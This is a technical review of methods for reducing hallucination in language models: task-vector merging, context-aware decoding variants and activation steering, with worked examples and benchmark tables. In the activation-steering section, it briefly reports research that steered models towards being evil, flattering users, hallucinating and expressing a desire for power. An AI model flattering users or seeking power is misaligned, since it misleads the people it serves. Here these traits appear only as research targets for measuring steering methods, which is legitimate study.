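Two task vectors interfere when one changes weights that the other depends on. In this invented example, vector A improves faithfulness, vector B makes the model friendlier, and the model has four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| Vector B | −0.50 | 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
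| Simple sum | 0.40 | 0.65 | −0.70 | −0.02 |
| After trimming to the largest half and sign agreement | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |

The vectors change weight 1 in opposite directions. Their sum moves it less than half as far as A would alone, and in the wrong direction for B, so both behaviours suffer. Both vectors change weight 3 in the same direction, so their sum moves it further than either vector would alone.

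TIES-Merging deals with this by first trimming each vector to its largest changes. Then, for each weight, it chooses the direction with the larger total and drops any change in the other direction. In the example, it keeps A's change to weight 1 and drops B's, so B keeps only its change to weight 2. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. Both methods can work on existing task vectors without further training, but they ignore curvature, and a large change to a weight is not necessarily an important one.

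Iurada and colleagues prevent interference earlier, during fine-tuning. Their method, TaLoS, computes the Fisher information of each weight in the pretrained model and trains only the weights with the lowest values, leaving 90 to 99% of them frozen. This works only if the weights that matter little for one task also matter little for the others. To test this, the researchers used data from one task to find the least important 10% of weights and deleted them. The model still performed about as well as before, including on the other tasks. A task vector confined to such weights should therefore have little effect on other behaviour, while the combined effect of changing many of them can still be enough for the model to learn its task.

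The table shows the results for T5-Large on a set of language tasks, again with 95% of the accuracy on a control task preserved when subtracting:

| Method | Accuracy with all vectors added | Share of single-task accuracy kept | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 51.7% | – | 51.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.4% | 85.3% | 41.5% |
| TIES-Merging | 74.3% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
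| DARE | 76.2% | 86.5% | 41.3% |
| TaLoS | 79.1% | 90.6% | 37.2% |

Trimming and sign agreement didn't improve absolute accuracy here and made subtraction less effective, though they were designed only for addition. They did help CLIP, where TIES-Merging raised the accuracy of the smallest combined model from 71.3% to 74.8%. TaLoS did best in all three columns for T5-Large. It also halved the time per training step and cut peak memory from 30 to 12 gigabytes, but it can't repair task vectors already trained in the ordinary way.

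Subtraction remained much harder for language than for images. Subtracting a task with TaLoS lowered the largest CLIP model's accuracy on that task from 65.5% to 10.7%, but lowered T5-Large's by less than 15 points.

EWR and TaLoS both use Fisher information to decide which weights to change. EWR makes its largest changes to the weights that matter most for hallucination, on the theory that they hold the unwanted behaviour, whereas TaLoS leaves important weights unchanged because other behaviour depends on them too. Iurada and colleagues tested TaLoS on tasks with definite right answers, so it is still unclear whether an anti-expert trained with TaLoS would remove hallucinations from dialogue with less damage to the conversation.

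## Contrasting predictions with and without the document, from 2023

DExperts and weight subtraction both need a trained anti-expert. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) removes that need with context-aware decoding (CAD), which runs the same model twice for every token, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. The run without the document serves as the anti-expert, because there the model can rely only on what it learned in training.

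The method targets errors in which a model answers from what it learned in training instead of from the document it was given. Shi and colleagues gave Meta's LLaMA a document saying that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times the country had won. LLaMA answered "Two", which was correct until 2022.

### One model as its own anti-expert

With $z_c$ for the logits with the document and $z_0$ for those without it, CAD chooses the next token from

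$$\tilde{P}(x_t) = \text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z_c - \alpha\,z_0\big)$$

The expression in brackets equals $z_c + \alpha(z_c - z_0)$. This is the DExperts formula, with the model given the document as both base model and expert. The ratio of expert to anti-expert probability is now the probability with the document divided by the probability without it, again raised to the power α.

Suppose someone asks what it costs to take a bicycle on the Tarn Island ferry. According to the document, the ferry carries bicycles free of charge, but most ferries in the training data charge for them. The reply begins "Bicycles cost", and three words can follow:

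| Next word | With document | Without document | Ratio | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| extra | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| nothing | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| five | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The document makes "nothing" four times as likely, but not likely enough to overtake "extra". CAD closes the gap.

CAD stores only one set of weights but runs two forward passes for every token. For short answers, the second pass adds little computation because its prompt leaves out the document. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, counted 1.18 times as many tokens for CAD as for ordinary sampling. For replies much longer than the document, the factor would approach 2. CAD also requires the model's logits, which commercial interfaces often don't provide.

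Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for news summaries and to 1 for questions whose document contradicts the model's memory. Those questions came from NQ-Swap, which replaces the correct answer in each passage with another name or date. The 30-billion-weight LLaMA gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time without CAD and 37.7% with it. On the CNN/DM summaries, CAD raised an automatic factuality score from 76.8 to 87.8.

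Training made a bigger difference than CAD did. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap without CAD and 77.1% with it, though it had an advantage because its instruction training included the original questions.

CAD may also have improved summaries in 2023 partly by making random sampling less random. Shi and colleagues drew tokens at random from the nucleus, both with and without CAD, and multiplying logits by 1 + α tends to concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. When Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) always took the most likely token instead, in *AdaCAD*, CAD slightly lowered the factual consistency of Llama 3 70B's summaries, from 91.4 to 91.0 on CNN/DM and from 85.3 to 84.3 on XSUM. But the two studies used different models and measures.

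### Why one strength does not suit every question

If a document gives the model no new information, all the ratios should be 1 and CAD should change nothing. In practice, a document also raises the probability of words simply because they appear in it.

Suppose the model is asked which day the ferry doesn't run, and it predicts the correct answer, "Sunday", even without the document. With the document, "Sunday" has a probability of 0.95 and the absurd answer "bicycles" has 0.05. Without the document, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001. The document makes "bicycles" 50 times as likely, so CAD with α = 1 raises its probability to 0.73. DExperts avoids such errors by first discarding tokens outside the base model's nucleus, a step that CAD's formula doesn't include.

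Similarly, when Wang and colleagues asked how many steps the CN Tower has, CAD responded with a story from the document about a police officer who climbed the stairs in 7 minutes and 52 seconds, which didn't answer the question.

To measure this damage, Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 70B answer 500 questions from memory, then put its answers into the documents so that document and memory agreed. Ordinary decoding scored 88.2%, while CAD scored 64.0%. CAD also reordered the most likely tokens about as much when document and memory agreed as when they conflicted.

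A fixed contrast strength also amplifies the effect of misleading documents. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) paired questions with passages they wrote to contain a plausible but wrong detail, such as a nearby year. Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.4% of the questions correctly with no passage, 36.2% with the passage, and 11.4% with the passage and CAD. One question was about when the United States normalised relations with China, which happened on 1 January 1979. The passage mentioned a major announcement in 1978, and with CAD the model answered "1978". That answer is not really faithful to the passage either, because the passage does not state that relations were normalised that year.

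### Setting the strength token by token

AdaCAD, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed α with a measure of how much the two predictions disagree. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence:

$$\alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p_c \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c + p_0)$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities with and without the document. With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 0 and 1. In the Sunday example it is 0.02, so "Sunday" keeps its probability of 0.95. In the bicycle example it is 0.09, which is too small for "nothing" to overtake "extra". "Extra" is still more likely, with a probability of 0.47 compared with 0.44.

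In the experiments, AdaCAD followed documents that contradicted memory less often than CAD did, but it kept nearly all the accuracy on documents that agreed with memory. Lowering CAD's fixed strength would not have matched AdaCAD. Even when Wang and colleagues tuned that strength, α, separately for each of five question sets with Llama 3 8B, CAD averaged 59.2%, compared with 62.6% for AdaCAD without tuning.

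The two predictions also tend to agree at the start of a longer text, where the wording is generic. Wang and colleagues therefore keep α at or above 0.3 for summaries.

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine three signals:

- The Rényi divergence $D_t$ is another measure of disagreement, and the chosen version gives more weight to unlikely tokens.
- The entropy gap $\Delta H_t$ is the amount by which the document reduces the model's uncertainty.
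- The margin $m_t$ is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens when the model has the document.

These set a weight λ between 0 and 1, which mixes the two predictions:

$$q(x_t) \propto p_c(x_t)^{\lambda_t}\; p_0(x_t)^{1-\lambda_t}$$

The table gives results for Llama 3 70B. The middle column is the average over six question sets, and the last two columns come from the test with 500 questions of each kind.

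| Method | Six question sets | Document contradicts memory | Document agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 66.5% | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD | 55.8% | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 68.7% | 62.8% | 86.4% |
| CoCoA | 77.9% | 80.8% | 86.6% |

CoCoA appears to combine the strengths of the other two. On five sets of questions that need longer answers, it raised an automatic faithfulness score for Llama 3.1 70B from 75.9 to 79.5, compared with 78.3 for AdaCAD. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82.3 with ordinary decoding. Each of CoCoA's signals seems to matter, since removing any one lowered Llama 3 8B's score on NQ-Swap from 79.2% to between 65.2% and 70.8%.

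However, the published formula can't produce these gains. If the model gives "extra" a higher probability than "nothing" both with and without the document, as in the bicycle example, then so does any mixture with λ between 0 and 1. CAD can reverse the order only because it extrapolates beyond the prediction with the document, using the equivalent of λ = 1 + α.

The formula for λ has a second problem. With the published settings it simplifies to

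$$\lambda_t = \sigma\big(5\log m_t - D_t - \Delta H_t\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. More disagreement lowers λ and thus the document's influence, although Khandelwal and colleagues write that it should do the opposite. Even with a margin of 0.9 and no disagreement at all, the document gets a weight of only 0.37. Their program probably works differently. Tao and Agrawal describe CoCoA as a version of CAD with a variable α, which would explain how it can go beyond ordinary decoding.

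Tao and Agrawal also reran both methods, and CoCoA's lead mostly disappeared. Across three models and ten question sets, it scored below AdaCAD in 22 of 30 comparisons. On NQ-Swap it led by one to two points, compared with 18 in the original results for Llama 3 70B. The rerun used different models. CoCoA's released code also prevents the model from stopping within the first few tokens, which suits long answers but not short ones. Removing this restriction raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on misleading passages from 17.6% to 64.6%.

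### When the document is wrong

Someone who asks what a contract says wants an answer from the contract, even if it contains a mistake, but someone who asks when Ireland became independent wants the true date, even if a search has turned up a bad page. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) uses the user's instruction to determine how the model should treat the document. In strict mode the model must answer from the document. In truth mode it must treat the document with suspicion, so faithfulness to the document is not required.

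Their method, intent-guided decoding, uses the following formula:

$$p(x_t) \propto p_{\text{user}}(x_t)\left(\frac{p_{\text{doc}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{mem}}(x_t)}\right)^{\lambda_t}$$

The base prediction $p_{\text{user}}$ comes from the user's prompt. For $p_{\text{doc}}$, the model receives the most relevant passage of the document and an instruction to follow it. For $p_{\text{mem}}$, the model answers from memory under three differently worded prompts, and the program averages the three predictions. Generating each token therefore requires predictions from five prompts.

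A positive λ moves the answer towards the document and a negative one towards memory. The size of λ depends on how much the two sources differ, and it is zero when their divergence is below 0.10. Its sign depends on the mode and on which source gives the more confident prediction. The program starts with a 90% preference for the document in strict mode and 30% in truth mode. It then reduces λ if the passage doesn't support the document's answer or if the three memory prompts give different answers.

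Before these steps, a filter checks whether memory is clearly better. It returns the remembered answer directly if the memory prompts favour that answer over the document's by a factor of at least three and the user's prompt doesn't favour the document's answer.

These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. SQuAD is a set of questions with correct passages.

| Mode and question set | Correct response | Ordinary decoding | Intent-guided |
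|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, NQ-Swap | The passage's false answer | 63.0% | 81.0% |
| Truth, NQ-Swap | The true answer | 42.0% | 77.0% |
| Strict, SQuAD | The passage's true answer | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Truth, SQuAD | The passage's true answer | 94.2% | 87.8% |

The same model answered 91.5% of the NQ-Swap questions correctly without any passage. With a false passage, it answered 42.0% correctly, even though the prompt included an instruction to put the truth first.

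Truth mode lowered accuracy on correct documents for all five models that Jin and colleagues tested, by up to 7.2 points. Their conflict tests use only false documents, so trusting memory is always the right choice there. In the World Cup question, by contrast, the document is correct and the model's memory is outdated, so truth mode could bring back the answer "Two".

Tao and Agrawal take a simpler approach, which they call no-worse decoding. If the predictions with and without the document are similar and the one without it is confident, the program uses the one without it. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the document, unless that is uncertain too, in which case it falls back on a contrast such as CoCoA. This happened for 1 to 2% of tokens. Removing the fallback hardly changed the results, so Tao and Agrawal conclude that choosing the right source matters more than blending the two.

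Their evidence for the method itself is mixed. In the main results, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on misleading passages from 36.2% to 66.0%. In a smaller test with 100 questions of each kind, the same model scored 31% with the method and 29% with ordinary decoding. Lee and colleagues tested no-worse decoding on six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found almost no change from ordinary sampling on average.

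### Keeping answers that the document supports

All of these methods adjust the probabilities before there is an answer to check. Accept-or-Repair, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, begins by checking a finished answer:

1. The model answers in the ordinary way, and if the answer occurs word for word in the passage, the program returns it unchanged.
2. If not, the model answers again without the passage, to show what its memory would say.
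3. The program generates up to two replacements, the first with CAD and the second with instructive decoding, a related method that contrasts the prompt with one telling the model to ignore the passage.
4. It returns the first replacement that occurs in the passage, and rejects any that repeats the remembered answer when the passage favours another. If neither replacement qualifies, it falls back on one that it hasn't rejected or on the original answer.

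On one question, the passage said that a basketball team's longest winning streak was 111 games. The model answered "111". CAD changed this to "two", while Accept-or-Repair kept it. On another question, the passage had been altered to date Irish independence to 1971. The model answered "1922" from memory, and Accept-or-Repair replaced it with "1971", the answer faithful to the passage.

The table shows average scores for six models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. "Strict prompt" means an instruction to answer only from the passage.

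| Method | False passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Strict prompt | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| No-worse decoding | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| Instructive decoding | 66.0 | 74.7 | 2.01 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Strict prompt and CAD | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

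Accept-or-Repair was the only method that clearly improved both scores. On ordinary passages, CAD turned 12.2% of the model's correct first answers into wrong ones, while Accept-or-Repair did so for 4 of 24,639.

When Lee and colleagues replaced the two contrastive decoders with fresh ordinary samples, the score on false passages fell by 6.1 points. This is some evidence that the contrast contributes meaningfully beyond the choice of source, at least once a check has picked out the answers that need changing.

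Word matching suits names and dates, where it worked better than an entailment classifier or asking the model to check itself, but it would work poorly for conversational replies. For whole sentences, the test ignores function words and words from the question, and requires every remaining word to occur in the document. "It does run on Sundays" passes because the ferry document contains "run" and "Sundays". "There is no Sunday ferry, but on another day your bike would travel free" fails because "day" is not in the document.

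### Contrasting instructions

CAD's formula can also be applied to text other than documents. A developer could strengthen a system prompt by comparing predictions with and without it, and α would set how strongly the prompt applies. This is similar to classifier-free guidance, which image generators use to make a picture follow its description.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on ordinary instructions by asking models to complete a proverb with an unusual word, such as ending "Better late than" with "early". The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA did so 25.8% of the time without CAD and 50.6% with it.

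Instructive decoding contrasts a model's predictions under two instructions, with the document in both prompts. In the table, it raised the score on false passages by almost six points without lowering the score on ordinary ones, perhaps because words that merely occur in the document gain little when both prompts contain it. Processing the document twice doubles the computation.

The strict prompt requires by far the least computation but gained only about two points. Adding CAD gained another seven points on false passages but lost three and a half on ordinary ones. More elaborate prompting has also had uneven results. Jin and colleagues compared their intent-guided decoder with a system in which several agents weigh conflicting evidence. For Qwen3-32B in truth mode, the multi-agent system averaged 65.0% over six question sets, compared with 51.0% for ordinary decoding and 74.0% for intent-guided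 decoding.

Direct comparisons with training are missing. Jin and colleagues discuss Context-DPO, which trains models to prefer answers that follow the document, and FaithfulRAG, which looks for conflicts between individual facts in the document and in the model's memory. Their baselines include none of Context-DPO, FaithfulRAG, CAD and AdaCAD.

### From single questions to dialogue

Almost all of these tests use single questions with short answers, and the rest use summaries or longer answers to one question. TofuEval comes closest to dialogue, because the model has to summarise what speakers said about a given topic in transcripts of conversations such as council meetings. With Llama 3 70B, an automatic score for factual consistency rose from 76.7 with ordinary decoding to 83.9 with CAD and 85.1 with AdaCAD. The gain was largest for topics that came up only briefly, where AdaCAD raised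 the score from 61.2 to 75.8.

One of CAD's summaries has two problems that such an average can hide. When asked about the 2016 budget, the model copied a sentence from the transcript almost word for word, then continued the meeting with a speech by an invented speaker. The consistency score would penalise the invented speech but not the copying. None of these studies reports density or another measure of copying, although CAD raises the probability of words that the document makes more likely.

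They also leave open whether the contrast makes replies less cooperative, as control tokens and weight arithmetic did in the comparison by Daheim and colleagues. One reason to expect this is that CAD would probably suppress questions such as "Which day would suit you?" That question fits many conversations about ferries, but adding a timetable probably makes it less likely, because the model then has facts to report, and so its ratio would be below 1.

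The contrast can weaken in conversations that go beyond one question. If the model has already told the traveller that bicycles go free, that reply stays in the conversation even when the program removes the document, so the two predictions should agree more closely. If the earlier reply was wrong, both predictions contain the same error.

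## Steering vectors added to activations, from 2022

CAD contrasts two predictions at the model's output. A steering vector applies a similar contrast earlier, to the activations in one or more layers, and later layers use the shifted activations.

### Making and using a vector

Most steering vectors act on the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers that the model keeps for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds its own result to it. The most common recipe has four steps:

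1. Collect examples that show the wanted behaviour and examples that show its opposite, ideally in pairs that differ in nothing else.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations of each set and subtract one average from the other.
4. Add the result, scaled by a steering factor, at the same layer for each token that the model generates.

In symbols, with *P* and *N* for the two sets, *h* for the activations and α for the steering factor:

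$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x), \qquad \tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha v$$

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per token, and the model processed these replies about the Tarn Island ferry:

| | Faithful reply | Hallucinated reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle question | (2, 3) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Sunday question | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
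| Average | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 1). If the current token in a new reply has the activations (1, 2), a steering factor of 0.5 moves them to (2, 2.5), close to the faithful examples. A factor of 4 moves them to (9, 6), far from anything in the table.

The vector captures every systematic difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. To build a vector that makes models refuse harmful requests, *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones. These sets differ in topic as well as in refusal, so the vector probably reflects both differences.

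### From single texts to trained directions

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reviews the early methods. Latent steering vectors (2022), like PPLM before them, required a new vector for each query. Activation addition (2023) used the same vector for different inputs and found it without optimisation. Contrastive activation addition (late 2023) takes the average difference over many contrasting examples. Inference-time intervention (2023), which aims at truthful answers, can take its direction from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether an attribute is present. The last three methods use the formula above, with one fixed vector and one steering factor.

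Adding the average difference in activations between two kinds of text may not be the best way to make a model produce one of them. ReFT-r1, from 2025, trains the vector instead. Its training data are replies written under an instruction to show some attribute. The model receives the same prompts without the instruction, and training adjusts the vector until the steered model gives those replies a high probability. During training, ReFT-r1 applies the vector only where the activations already express the attribute, but after training it adds the vector with equal strength everywhere.

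Trained vectors can steer a model much more effectively than average-difference vectors. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. On a classification task about psychopathic traits, an average-difference vector raised accuracy from 50% to 53%, while three trained vectors reached 97 to 99%. The gap was smaller for free-form replies meant to express a desire for power. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average-difference vector raised the score from 1.87 to 2.95, and the trained vectors to between 3.30 and 3.62.

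Sparse autoencoders, which also supplied the labels for *Steerable by Design*, offer directions without any contrasting examples. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands:

$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Most of the strengths $f_j$ are zero for any given token. To steer, someone finds a feature that matches the wanted behaviour, such as one active in text about timetables, and adds its direction $d_j$ to the activations. The autoencoder learns these directions by reconstructing activations, and its training doesn't measure how adding one changes the output. That may be why these directions steered less well than even average differences on AxBench, a benchmark with hundreds of target concepts.

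### Why prompting acts differently

The simplest way to steer a model is to tell it what to do, and activation steering has often worked less well than that. Heyman and Vandeputte looked for the reason by treating a prompt as a kind of activation steering. They let the model write a reply under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and then ran the model over the same reply without the instruction. The difference in activations at each token is the instruction's effect:

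$$\Delta_t = h_t(\text{with instruction}) - h_t(\text{without instruction})$$

In a 3-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2, the instruction changed some tokens strongly and barely affected others, whereas a constant steering vector would give $\Delta_t$ the same size at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte report the same uneven effect for other models and attributes.

Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps the single direction but calculates a separate strength for each token from that token's activations:

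$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha\,\lambda(h_t)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the vector *v*, the weights *w* and the number *b*. In the two-number example, let *v* be (2, 1), *w* be (1, 0), *b* be −1 and α be 1. A token with activations (2, 1) has a strength of 1, so its activations become (4, 2). A token with activations (1, 3) has a strength of 0, so its activations don't change. Setting the strength separately for each token resembles how a model uses an instruction, because the attention mechanism also compares each token's activations with the instruction's to determine how much information to take from it.

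PSR is trained on replies that the model writes under an instruction, after judges remove those that are incoherent or lack the requested attribute. Training minimises the squared difference between the activations PSR produces and those the instruction produced. A second version instead maximises the probability of the instructed replies, as ReFT-r1 does.

Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, flattering users and hallucinating. They used a language model to score how strongly each trait appeared in the replies. The table gives the average score across the three traits, at the steering factor where the replies were as coherent as those from prompting. All the trained methods here use the squared-difference objective.

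| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When only one layer was steered, using a separate strength for each token added between 9 and 25 points. Steering every layer made a bigger difference, and PSR then had little advantage over constant vectors. The model's later layers seem to correct some of the unevenness. Compared with no steering, a constant vector moves the activations further from those under prompting in the layer where it is added, but closer to them in later layers. When PSR was applied to all layers of Llama 3.2, the activations from the tenth layer onwards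 were more similar to those under prompting than the activations for two paraphrases of the same instruction were to each other.

PSR did less well on format instructions, such as "Include two sections". The all-layer version trained on reply probabilities followed them 71.9% of the time with Gemma 2 9B, while prompting reached 85.7%. Prompting also did better with Microsoft's Phi-3 mini, and PSR did slightly better with two other models. Part of the problem is that a single vector cannot express a detail that changes from prompt to prompt, such as the number of sections, and five of the twelve instruction types contain such a detail.

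Combining the instruction with PSR worked better than either alone. With Mistral 7B, the instruction alone worked 61.8% of the time. Adding one-layer PSR raised this to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. With Gemma 2 9B, the combination reached 93.1% and coherence hardly changed.

### One formula for weights and activations

The section on why weight differences combine found that a weight edit amounts to an activation shift that varies with the input. Xu and colleagues make this exact for a single linear layer, which multiplies its input *h* by a matrix of weights *W* and adds a fixed list of numbers *b*, called the bias. They write fine-tuning, LoRA and activation steering as one formula:

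$$h_{\text{out}} = (W + \alpha\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + \alpha\,\Delta b)$$

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and memory than full fine-tuning. It freezes *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product serves as $\Delta W$. The methods differ in which part of the formula they change. The last column gives the count for an example layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

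| Method | Shift in the layer's output | Numbers to set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole layer | $\alpha(\Delta W h + \Delta b)$ | 16.8 million |
| LoRA with rank 8 | $\alpha BAh$ | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | $\alpha\Delta b$ | 4,096 |

Of the three methods, only the steering vector adds the same shift for every input. The formula is simple algebra, but the claim that all three methods affect the model's behaviour in the same way as α grows needs evidence.

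To test it, Xu and colleagues separate two effects. Preference is the model's tendency towards the target attribute, and utility is its ability to write a coherent, relevant reply whether or not the attribute is present. They measure both with a pair of answers to the same question, $A_p$ with the attribute and $A_n$ without it:

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_p) + P(A_n)}{1 - P(A_p) - P(A_n)}$$

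Suppose the attribute is friendliness, and the model gives a friendly answer about the ferry a probability of 0.02 and a curt one 0.01. Preference is 0.69 and utility is −3.48. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.006 and 0.001, preference rises to 1.79 and utility falls to −4.95.

The utility measure wrongly treats the two prepared answers as the only good ones, so utility falls if the steered model assigns a higher probability to a third answer that is friendly and correct. The formulas also assume that preference and utility are independent.

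Xu and colleagues tested steering vectors, LoRA and fine-tuning of a single layer on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found similar curves for all three methods. Preference rose in a nearly straight line for small steering factors, then levelled off. Utility was highest when the steering factor was near zero and declined as the factor moved away in either direction, though in a few cases slight steering improved it.

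### The region of valid activations

Why should strong steering damage a reply at all? Xu and colleagues propose that training confines activations to a limited region, which they call a manifold, and that the later layers learn to handle only activations in or near it. In the two-number example, (2, 2.5) would be near this region and (9, 6) far outside it. They describe the damage with a validity factor *D*, which lies between 0 and 1 and falls with distance from the region:

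$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the steering factor at which the activations meet the region, and *L* and *p* set how quickly validity falls. Positive and negative steering each have their own three values. Preference and utility then follow

$$\text{preference} = (k\alpha + c)\,D(\alpha) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = c'\,D(\alpha) + b'$$

where *k* measures how well the steering direction matches the attribute, and the remaining letters are constants. Steering therefore has two effects on preference, a direct push and a loss of validity, but only the loss of validity affects utility. With invented values ($L = 4$, $p = 1$, $k = 1$, $c' = 3$ and zero for the other constants), the formulas give:

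| Steering factor | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Beyond a factor of 2, stronger steering makes the model worse at writing and also weakens the attribute.

The evidence for this account is that the formulas fit the measured curves closely, with R², the share of variation explained, above 0.95 in most cases across the two models and three datasets. But the preference formula has up to nine adjustable numbers for each curve, which is enough to fit many smooth curves with a single hump. Xu and colleagues also assumed the region instead of measuring it. A direct test would locate the region using activations from ordinary text and check whether replies get worse as steered activations move away from it. For now, the fits show that the decline is regular, and the region is a plausible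 explanation for it.

Xu and colleagues used the account to design a training objective called SPLIT, which keeps both prepared answers probable while enforcing a minimum gap between them. With Gemma, steering vectors trained with SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, relevance and fluency, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier objective. With Qwen, the score rose only from 1.64 to 1.65, which is weak evidence of an improvement because the test had only 80 questions.

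### Training one layer to reproduce the shift

A developer can make a constant steering vector permanent by adding it to a layer's bias, provided that the layer has a bias and the vector applies to every token. Two recent methods also make steering permanent, but the shift they add to the activations depends on the input.

At Meta, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) developed CASAL to make models admit when they don't know something. Here hallucination means giving a wrong answer from memory, and the model has no document to check. The method has three steps:

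1. The program asks the model each question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong.
2. It records the activations at one layer for the last token of each question, and subtracts the average for known questions from the average for unknown ones. This gives a vector *v*. The target for each unknown question is its own activation plus α*v*, and the target for each known question is its activation minus α*v*.
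3. Training adjusts part of that one layer until its output comes close to the targets.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}\big\|a_\theta(x) - (a_0(x) + \alpha v)\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big\|a_\theta(x) - (a_0(x) - \alpha v)\big\|^2$$

where $a_0$ is the layer's original output and $a_\theta$ its output during training. Suppose known questions have an activation of 1 and unknown ones −1, so that *v* is −2. With α = 0.5, the targets are 2 and −2, and the gap between the groups doubles. A constant vector would move both groups in the same direction and leave the gap as it was. This may explain why contrastive activation addition, which reduced hallucination about as much, also made the model worse at questions it could answer.

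The reductions in hallucination vary more than the abstract's figure of about 30 to 40%. On TriviaQA, the share of unknown questions that the model answered wrongly fell from 50.7% to 32.4%, a relative reduction of 36%. On PopQA it fell by more than two thirds, from 74.4% to 23.4%. Yang and colleagues also trained the model on TriviaQA and tested it on EntityQA, where they report a drop from 50.7% to 11.7%. The size of that drop is uncertain because the starting figure is identical to TriviaQA's and may be a copying error.

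CASAL lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 85.1% on PopQA questions that the model could answer, but hardly changed it on the same kind of question from TriviaQA. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics changed by at most half a point.

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced hallucination nearly as much as CASAL, whose main advantage is that it needs less data and computation. With 640 training examples, CASAL matched or beat methods that used 12,800, and it needed about a thirtieth of the computation per token that LoRA did. It needs less computation because its loss depends only on one layer's output, so training never has to run the rest of the model. Yang and colleagues tested only short answers and left longer replies for future work.

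### Calculating the edit without training

Steer2Edit goes from a steering vector to new weights in a single calculation. It considers each attention head and each neuron separately and asks how much that component already contributes to the vector's direction. For a component with weights *W* and average input μ, the importance score is the cosine of the angle between the vector *v* and the component's output for that input:

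$$g = \cos(v,\, W\mu)$$

A positive score means that the component usually writes in the wanted direction, and a negative score means that it writes against it. The edit is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat{v}\,\hat{k}^\top, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{W^\top v}{\|W^\top v\|}$$

Multiplying this by an input *h* shows what it does:

$$\Delta W h = \lambda\,\hat{v}\;\frac{v^\top W h}{\|W^\top v\|}$$

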